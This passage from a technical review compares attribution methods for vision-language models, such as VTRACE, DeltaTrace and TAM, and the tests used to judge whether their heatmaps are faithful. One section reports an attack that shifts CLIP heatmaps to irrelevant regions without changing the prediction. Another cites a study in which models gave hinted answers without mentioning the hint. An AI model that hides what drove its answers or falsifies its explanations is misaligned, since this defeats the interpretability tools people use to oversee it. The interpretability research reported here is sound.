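Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE with Qwen3-VL-8B on six sets of visual questions, including maths problems, puzzles and college exams. The model wrote one response to each question, including its reasoning, and every method explained that response. In the deletion and insertion tests, they changed the input in up to 20 steps by blurring parts of the image and replacing words of the question with padding, and tracked the probability of the original response.

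Two of the seven baselines, ReAGent and HETA, are not described above. ReAGent replaces input tokens with plausible alternatives and measures the effect, while HETA adds second-order terms to a gradient method. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's separate results on the six benchmarks.

| Method | Image only: insertion (higher is better) | Image only: deletion (lower is better) | Image and text: insertion | Image and text: deletion |
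|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| HETA | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.514 | 0.269 |
| FlowTracer | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| IFR | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

VTRACE had the best score in all 24 comparisons behind these averages. Against the best baseline on each benchmark, it improved insertion by 6.8% and deletion by 9.3% for image tokens alone, and insertion by 7.1% and deletion by 18.0% for both modalities. For image tokens alone, the newer FlashTrace was no better on insertion than AttnLRP and barely better than rollout, a method from 2020.

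VTRACE also did best with Qwen3-VL-4B and the smallest InternVL3.5 model tested. With InternVL3.5-8B, it narrowly lost one comparison to rollout and another to FlashTrace. It is also fast, taking a median of 0.26 seconds to explain a whole response.

The ablations show which steps matter:

| Version | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Image and text: insertion | Image and text: deletion |
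|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without balancing image and text | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Most of the gain comes from the indirect paths. Balancing the modalities adds only 0.008 to the insertion score, although the paper presents the imbalance as one of two main problems. The indirect paths may already correct part of the imbalance. Before any balancing, the image received 0.7% of the answer's credit through direct links, 6.2% through paths of up to eight links, and 8.5% through all paths.

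The maps are still imperfect. For four photographs, Yuan and colleagues blurred each patch in turn and checked how much of the measured effect fell within each method's top 20% of patches. In two photographs, VTRACE's top patches accounted for 50% and 42% of the effect, compared with 46% and 35% for the best baseline. VTRACE tied with FlowTracer in the third and did worse than AttnLRP in the fourth, a snooker scene where it also marked the player and the edge of the table. Yuan and colleagues suggest that VTRACE can miss regions that the model doesn't clearly mention in its reasoning.

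### Whether a sum of paths measures influence

Multiplying link scores assumes that influence passes through each token proportionally. In a transformer, changing a patch also changes the attention weights and the output of the feed-forward networks, so the links would be different without the patch. Walker and Ewetz say that their linear model isn't meant to approximate the transformer's non-linear computation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the hidden states change. Pan and colleagues describe FlashTrace's scores as contributions rather than direct causal effects.

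VTRACE makes further simplifications. Its links cover only attention, not the feed-forward networks, which contributed heavily to the correct word's lead in the VLM tests described earlier. It also drops negative scores, so it can't show evidence against an answer.

Averaging the links over layers also makes VTRACE count paths that information can't take within one run. For example, information that reaches "badge" in layer 30 isn't available when the answer attends to "badge" in layer 2. Some of these paths do reflect real influence, because late layers affect which word the model writes, and later tokens can then read that word from the first layer on. However, the model chooses "badge" at the position before it, while the links into "badge" describe what its own position read after the choice.

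*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) handles non-linear layers by comparing two runs, one with the original prompt and one with the chosen tokens masked. Suppose part of a network outputs $\max(0, a - 1)$, and masking lowers $a$ from 3 to 0. The output then falls from 2 to 0. The gradient at $a = 3$ is 1, which would predict a fall of 3. DeltaTrace instead uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs, 2/3, which gives the correct fall of 2.

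With this rule in every layer, the token scores add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability. The individual scores aren't measured, and they depend on DeltaTrace's choice to split the joint effect equally when two inputs change together. DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 text tasks with Qwen3-8B, ahead of FlashTrace and five other methods. Liang and colleagues didn't test it on images.

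VTRACE's token ranking can still be useful if its linear assumption is wrong, because the deletion and insertion tests that support the ranking measure real changes in the model's output. But those tests don't show that the 8.5% above is the share of the answer that came from the image.

### Whether a replayed response shows what the model would have said

Like ERCR's tests, VTRACE's keep the response fixed when the image is altered. This keeps the comparison between methods fair, but the reasoning still includes the claim that the man is wearing a cap with a badge after the cap has been blurred. The answer "police officer" may then stay just as likely, even if the model would never have reached it without seeing the cap.

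The test scores the whole response, so it can detect the loss at the words "cap" and "badge". But it averages over every word. If blurring the cap lowers the probability of one word in a 100-word response from 0.9 to 0.1, the geometric mean of the word probabilities falls by only about 2%. A patch that affects the wording of many unimportant phrases could easily rank higher.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, showed that evidence can keep influencing a text model's answer after the evidence itself is removed. They added a hint, such as a professor's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, to multiple-choice questions. For 40 questions, they collected responses in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint, gave the model the first part of its old reasoning, and let it finish 100 times. The more of the old reasoning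 it received, the more often it gave the hinted answer.

They also found that a model often restates an idea after someone deletes it from the reasoning. A new response to the photograph with the cap blurred might therefore still reach "police officer" from the man's belt or car. In that case, the cap would have influenced the original response even though the model could reach the same answer without it.

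Dong and colleagues did let the model continue freely. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens while Qwen3-4B regenerated its responses to text-only maths problems. Blocking the tokens with the most flow changed 45.9% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the least flow. Flow through the reasoning therefore helps predict what the answer depends on, at least in that setting.

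The same approach would work for images. An experimenter could blur the cap and have the model answer both with its original reasoning and with new reasoning written from the beginning. Suppose it says "police officer" 90% of the time with the original photograph, 88% with the blurred one and the old reasoning, and 40% when it starts again. The cap then had a large effect on the answer, almost entirely through the written reasoning. Generating 100 new responses for each of 176 patches would take 17,600 responses for one photograph, so the method is practical only for a few regions already chosen using a map that takes less computation.

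## Testing whether a map is right

The methods described so far produce a map for any word, right or wrong. A developer can check a map in four steps:

1. Decide whether the map should show location, routing or dependence.
2. Choose a test that measures the same thing. For location, compare the map with an outline. For routing, block attention to the marked patches. For dependence, change the marked region and measure the probability of the original word.
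3. Add controls. Repeat the test on a random region of the same size, and make the map again for another word and another picture.
4. If the test fails, hide or restore other parts of the picture to find out whether the fault lies in the map, in the test, or in how the model uses the picture.

These tests are still necessary when a map is sharply focused, because the VLM Reliability Probe found that sharpness barely predicts whether the model's answer is correct.

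### What overlap with an outline can show

Overlap is the right test for a map of where an object is, but it doesn't measure whether the model's answer depends on that region. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) show this in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*. For questions such as "Is there a tennis racket?", they used the box that people had drawn around the object as the map, so its location was correct by construction. When they deleted the patches inside the box first, the VLM's confidence hardly fell in their examples. The model may have relied on the wording of the question, or on other parts of the scene such as the tennis court.

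A faithful map can also score poorly on overlap, as in the earlier example of a model that recognises dogs partly by their leads. Choosing a method by IoU alone would favour maps that leave out such shortcuts.

Published overlap scores can also be higher than a user should expect. When a word has several tokens, Wahba and colleagues follow the protocol of TAM, the corrected logit-lens map, and score the token whose map fits the outline best, but a user without an outline can't tell which token that is.

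### Deleting regions when the output is text

Replaying the original answer, as in ERCR's fixed-text test, keeps the wording fixed, but the experimenter still has to decide how to score an answer of several tokens. Ky and colleagues multiply the tokens' probabilities, which makes long answers look uncertain even when every token is likely. For example, an answer of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each scores 0.12.

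*DocAttriBench* (2026), which looks for the part of a document behind an answer, uses the perplexity instead:

$$\rho = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, x)\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is token $i$ of the answer, $N$ is the number of tokens and $x$ is the picture. The perplexity of the twenty tokens is 1.11, the same as for a single token with a probability of 0.9. A region gets a positive score if masking it raises the perplexity. Because perplexity averages over tokens, a map for one word should be tested on that word alone.

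Answers also differ in how likely they are without any picture. *Saliency-R1* (2026) therefore scales the average log-likelihood $\ell$ of the model's own answer between its values for a blank image and for the original:

$$s(x') = \frac{\ell(x') - \ell(x_{\text{blank}})}{\ell(x) - \ell(x_{\text{blank}})}$$

If the log-likelihood is −0.2 with the original image, −2.2 with the blank image and −1.2 after deletion, the score is 0.5. The score becomes unstable when the original and blank images give nearly the same likelihood. The answer then barely depends on the image, so a deletion test provides little evidence about which region matters.

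The result also depends on what replaces a deleted region. Ky and colleagues use a heavily blurred copy of the image, because black patches can be so unlike the training images that the model behaves erratically. Blur removes detail but keeps the overall colours and lighting. A blurred lawn is still green, so the model could still answer "green" even if its answer depended on the lawn. Repainting the lawn another colour would be a better test for a question about colour. Blur is suited to questions about printed text.

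*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* averages over three ways of removing a region: dropping its token from the sequence, blocking attention to the token, and replacing it with zeros. An average is less sensitive to the quirks of any one method, but separate results would also show whether the conclusion depends on the method.

*AnswerMap* uses a matched random region as its control. That region should be similar in shape as well as size, because one large hole can damage a picture differently from several scattered ones.

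A map can get a good deletion score even if it gives a high score to a region that counts against the answer. The faithfulness violation test removes only the region with the largest score and checks the direction of the effect. If the map gives that region a positive score but removing it makes the answer more likely, the map fails. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, raw attention failed in 40% of cases, compared with 6% for attention multiplied by its gradient. The models tested were older than today's VLMs. Standard measures mostly missed these failures, partly because they average over many regions and the error may affect only the top one.

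### Changing the model

A map that explains a model should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and remaking the map. A second check used models trained on randomised labels. The paper found that judging maps by eye can favour methods that make compelling pictures but depend too little on the model or its training data.

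A common version of the check randomises the layers one after another and compares the maps at each stage. The result depends on the measure of similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the built-in map of a medical image classifier appeared to fail clearly when judged by cosine similarity, which was still 0.963 after full randomisation. However, the top tenth of patches before and after randomisation overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

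Smooth maps without negative values often have a high cosine similarity even when their peaks are in different places. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their brightest patches differ. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares how the maps rank the pixels and the pattern of edges in each map. It leaves out structural similarity, which can stay deceptively high.

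*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argued that the check can penalise good methods. Resetting the top layers barely affects some statistics of the network's activations, so a map with little noise should still somewhat resemble the original. Another method can score better just because its maps are noisier. The check is therefore useful for catching methods that ignore the model, but not for ranking the others.

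These four papers tested image classifiers. In a VLM, an experimenter could reset the language model's layers, replay the original answer and compare the maps from before and after the reset. Published controls for VLMs change the input instead, as *AnswerMap* did with blank and swapped pictures.

*CREG* (2026) applied such controls to maps for questions about spatial relations. It compared the directions in which each map's scores lay around a reference object with the direction of the object the question asked about. The directions were no more accurate when measured around the reference object than around random points. When one object moved, its new direction and location explained little of the variation between maps, most of which came from differences between the pictures. A map can therefore depend strongly on the picture but only weakly on the relation in the question.

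### Scoring the picture and the question together

A deletion test removes parts of the picture but leaves the question intact, so the model may still be able to answer from the text. Synergistic Faithfulness, a measure Ky and colleagues published in May 2026, tests how much the picture and the question contribute jointly. It uses the same kind of four-part sum used to calculate interactions between words and patches in CLIP.

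A method first ranks the image patches and the words of the question. Let $I_k$ and $T_k$ be the top fraction $k$ of each, and let $f$ be the probability of the original answer. The deletion part is

$$S_{\text{del}}(k) = f(I \setminus I_k,\, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k,\, T) - f(I,\, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T)$$

The insertion part $S_{\text{ins}}(k)$ starts from a blurred picture and a masked question, and restores the top-ranked parts instead. The final score averages the two over all values of $k$:

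$$F_{\text{syn}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \left(S_{\text{del}}(k) + S_{\text{ins}}(k)\right) dk$$

The table gives invented probabilities for three questions about the dog photograph, at one step of the deletion part.

| Question | Everything visible | Region hidden | Word hidden | Both hidden | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a lead?", which needs both | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
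| "What colour is the grass?", answered from habit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "Which barking animal is this?", where either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The sum for the first question is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.6. The sum for the second is zero because the region makes no difference with or without the word.

The measure can identify joint use of the picture and the question, but the third question shows that it doesn't solve the problem of judging maps when either one is enough. Ky and colleagues introduced it because ordinary deletion gives a perfect map the worst possible score when the text can replace the picture. But if the picture can also replace the text, the interaction is negative. A map that ranks the dog and the word "barking" first would then reach −0.8 early and could score below a random ranking.

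On 200 examples, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the Shapley interaction index, a more thorough calculation that averages the interaction over many combinations of visible inputs. The measure took 11 seconds per example, and the index took 281. To make the index computable, Ky and colleagues grouped the top-ranked patches into one unit and the top-ranked words into another, so the two calculations were already similar.

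They then compared eight methods on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The datasets were RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, CVBench and MMStar. The last column adjusts for differences between models, datasets and examples.

| Method | RePOPE | CVBench | MMStar | Adjusted gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
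| Random ranking | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.011 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.016 |
| Input × gradient | 0.083 | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.017 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.026 |
| Attention rollout | 0.090 | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.028 |
| AttnLRP | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.029 |
| LLaVA-CAM, built for VLMs | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.008 |
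| TAM, built for VLMs | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.008 |

A random ranking scores above zero because every ranking ends with the whole picture and question hidden or restored, which produces the same interaction. Rankings differ only in how early that interaction appears. The three attention-based methods beat the random ranking by more than three times as much as TAM and LLaVA-CAM did. Ky and colleagues suggest that the two methods built for VLMs work too much like object detectors and fail to capture how the model combines picture and text.

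This seems to contradict the gains reported for TAM. In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test, hiding the region that rollout marked changed 9.5% of correct answers, compared with 33.2% for TAM. Wahba and colleagues also found that TAM outlined objects much better than relevance propagation did.

The kind of word being explained could partly account for the conflict. Ky and colleagues mapped answers such as "Yes" or the letter "A". TAM compares image tokens with a word's output weights, which makes sense for "dog", but there is little reason to expect an image token to match the weights for "A". Wahba and colleagues' results fit this explanation. TAM had a better deletion score than relevance propagation with five of six models for object words on Pascal VOC, but with only two of six for answers to questions on VQAv2.

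Synergistic Faithfulness also scores how a method ranks the words, which a heatmap doesn't show. Ky and colleagues left out EAGLE, the region search described earlier, because it ranks only parts of the picture. They ranked the methods by picture tests and by text tests, found almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.06), and took this as evidence that the separate tests fail. But the correlation may be low simply because some methods rank patches well and words badly.

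The text ranking doesn't fully explain rollout's lead over TAM, because rollout also did better in picture-only tests on RePOPE with LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL. With Qwen2.5-VL, both methods scored close to zero in these tests. The benchmark is good evidence against using TAM to explain a "Yes" or a multiple-choice letter, but much weaker evidence about TAM's maps for object names in captions.

### Whether the word "a" should have a map

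Function words such as "a" and "the" name nothing visible, so Func-IoU counts any activity in their maps as an error. Wahba and colleagues dispute this. In a caption that begins "A woman" and ends "leads a horse", WISH marks part of the woman for the first "A" and part of the horse for the "a" before "horse". They call this look-ahead grounding, meaning that the model uses an object's region before it names the object.

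They propose two measures. Function-Word Perturbation (FWP) hides the region that a function word's map ranks highest and records how far the log-probability of the following noun falls. It then subtracts the average fall when the maps of the caption's other function words choose the region:

$$\text{FWP}(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(d_{t,t}(b) - \frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{s \neq t} d_{t,s}(b)\right)$$

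Here $d_{t,s}(b)$ is the drop in log-probability of the noun that function word $t$ introduces, after hiding the top fraction $b$ of the map for function word $s$. The inner sum runs over the $m_t$ other function words in the same caption, and $N$ is the number of function words tested. Suppose hiding the region for the second "a" lowers the log-probability of "horse" by 1.2, and hiding the region for the first "A" lowers it by 0.3. FWP is then 0.9, but it would be zero if the two maps were identical.

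Function-Word Segmentation (FWS) compares the map with object outlines, using a version of IoU that needs no cut-off. It takes the map's overlap with the object the caption names next and subtracts the average overlap with the caption's other objects. If the overlap is 20% with the horse, which is named next, and 15% with the woman, FWS is 5 points.

Wahba and colleagues tested six VLMs on 2,984 nouns from captions of Pascal VOC photographs. Each noun had to be the first mention of its kind of object. The function words included articles, prepositions, conjunctions and numerals. The table averages FWP over hidden fractions from 0 to 90%, and its second column gives the effect of deletion on the function word.

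| Method | Deletion, function word | FWP | FWS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1.24 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Attention × gradient | 1.26 | 0.35 | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.36 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Relevance propagation | 1.33 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| DEX-AR | 1.32 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| TAM | 1.03 | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| WISH | 1.57 | 0.52 | 2.68 |

FWP is positive for every method, so the effect doesn't depend on how WISH makes its maps. A value of 0.52 means that hiding the function word's own region reduces the noun's probability by a factor about 1.7 times as large as hiding another function word's region does. The overlap result is weaker, since the margin in favour of the coming object is less than 3 points even for WISH's map. Including numerals also makes the finding less surprising, because a model has to process the part of the image showing the children before it can write "three children".

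FWP is a better test than Func-IoU. Func-IoU catches a real fault, since a bright patch that appears for every word shouldn't count as evidence for any of them. But FWP also gives no credit to a pattern shared by every word, and unlike Func-IoU, it doesn't penalise a map for marking the next object. The dispute also affects how to read TAM's results, because much of its improvement in F1-IoU on OpenPSG came from making the maps for function words darker.

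### Heatmaps that someone has altered

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (ICML 2026) shows that an attacker can move a CLIP heatmap to an irrelevant part of the picture without changing CLIP's prediction, so a stable prediction doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is trustworthy. The attacker changes the picture too slightly for people to notice and doesn't alter the model's weights. The attack worked on several versions of CLIP and with several explanation methods, using pictures from ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30K. Ordinary attacks, which try to change the prediction, didn't move the heatmaps in the same way even when they altered the picture much more.

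The paper concludes that the heatmaps don't faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. But the model may instead reach the same prediction in a different way on the altered picture, in which case the new map could be accurate. A deletion test on the altered picture could help distinguish these explanations. If hiding the newly marked region has no more effect than hiding a random one, the map is misleading.

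### When hiding the right region changes nothing

A deletion test can fail even when the map has found exactly what the question asks about. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, which found such cases in 40% to 97% of samples, measures how far blurring the relevant region shifts the probabilities for the next word:

$$\text{VSI} = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x, q)\, \log \frac{p(w \mid x, q)}{p(w \mid x_\sigma, q)}$$

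Here $q$ is the question, $x_\sigma$ is the picture with the region blurred, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Zhang counts a sample as insensitive if this visual sensitivity index is below 0.05. If only "yes" and "no" are possible, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.78 gives almost exactly 0.05. So for some samples counted as insensitive, the model's probabilities may have changed noticeably, though not enough to change the answer.

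A control on 200 samples shows that Qwen3-VL-8B wasn't ignoring the pictures. Of these samples, 41.5% were insensitive to blurring the region, but only 6.0% were insensitive to blurring the whole picture, so most of those that didn't respond to the region blur did respond to the whole-picture blur. Blurring the whole picture may also make a model less certain in general, so the control doesn't prove that the surroundings contained the evidence for the answer.

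The same questions tended to be insensitive in different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. Questions whose answers are easy to guess from the scene would produce this pattern. Zhang suggests that similar pretraining of the models' vision components may also contribute.

Less sensitive samples did not always have higher error rates. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about whether an object was present, the error rate was 10.5% for the least sensitive fifth of samples and zero for the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests finer visual details, the least sensitive fifth had a lower error rate than the most sensitive fifth (15.0% against 25.0%).

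In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and colleagues (2026) covered the object in question with a black mask or box, or replaced it with another object. In one example, the model still answered that a baseball glove was present after these changes. Replacing an object is a stronger test than blurring it, because the new picture contains evidence against the old answer.

Two further tests help explain why hiding a marked region had no effect. One shows the model only that region, and the other hides the whole picture.

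| Hide the marked region | Show only the marked region | Hide the whole picture | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word becomes less likely | Either result | Word becomes less likely | The answer depended on the region |
| No change | Word stays likely | Word becomes less likely | The region is enough, but so is other evidence in the picture |
| No change | Word becomes less likely | Word becomes less likely | The answer depended on other regions, and the map missed them |
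| No change | Word stays likely | No change | The model can answer without the picture |

The controls still matter here because a picture with only one region visible may confuse the model. The last row shows that the model didn't need the picture, but it may still have used it. If "green" stays just as likely with the whole photograph hidden, a map that marks the lawn can still locate the grass correctly, but it doesn't show why the model answered "green".
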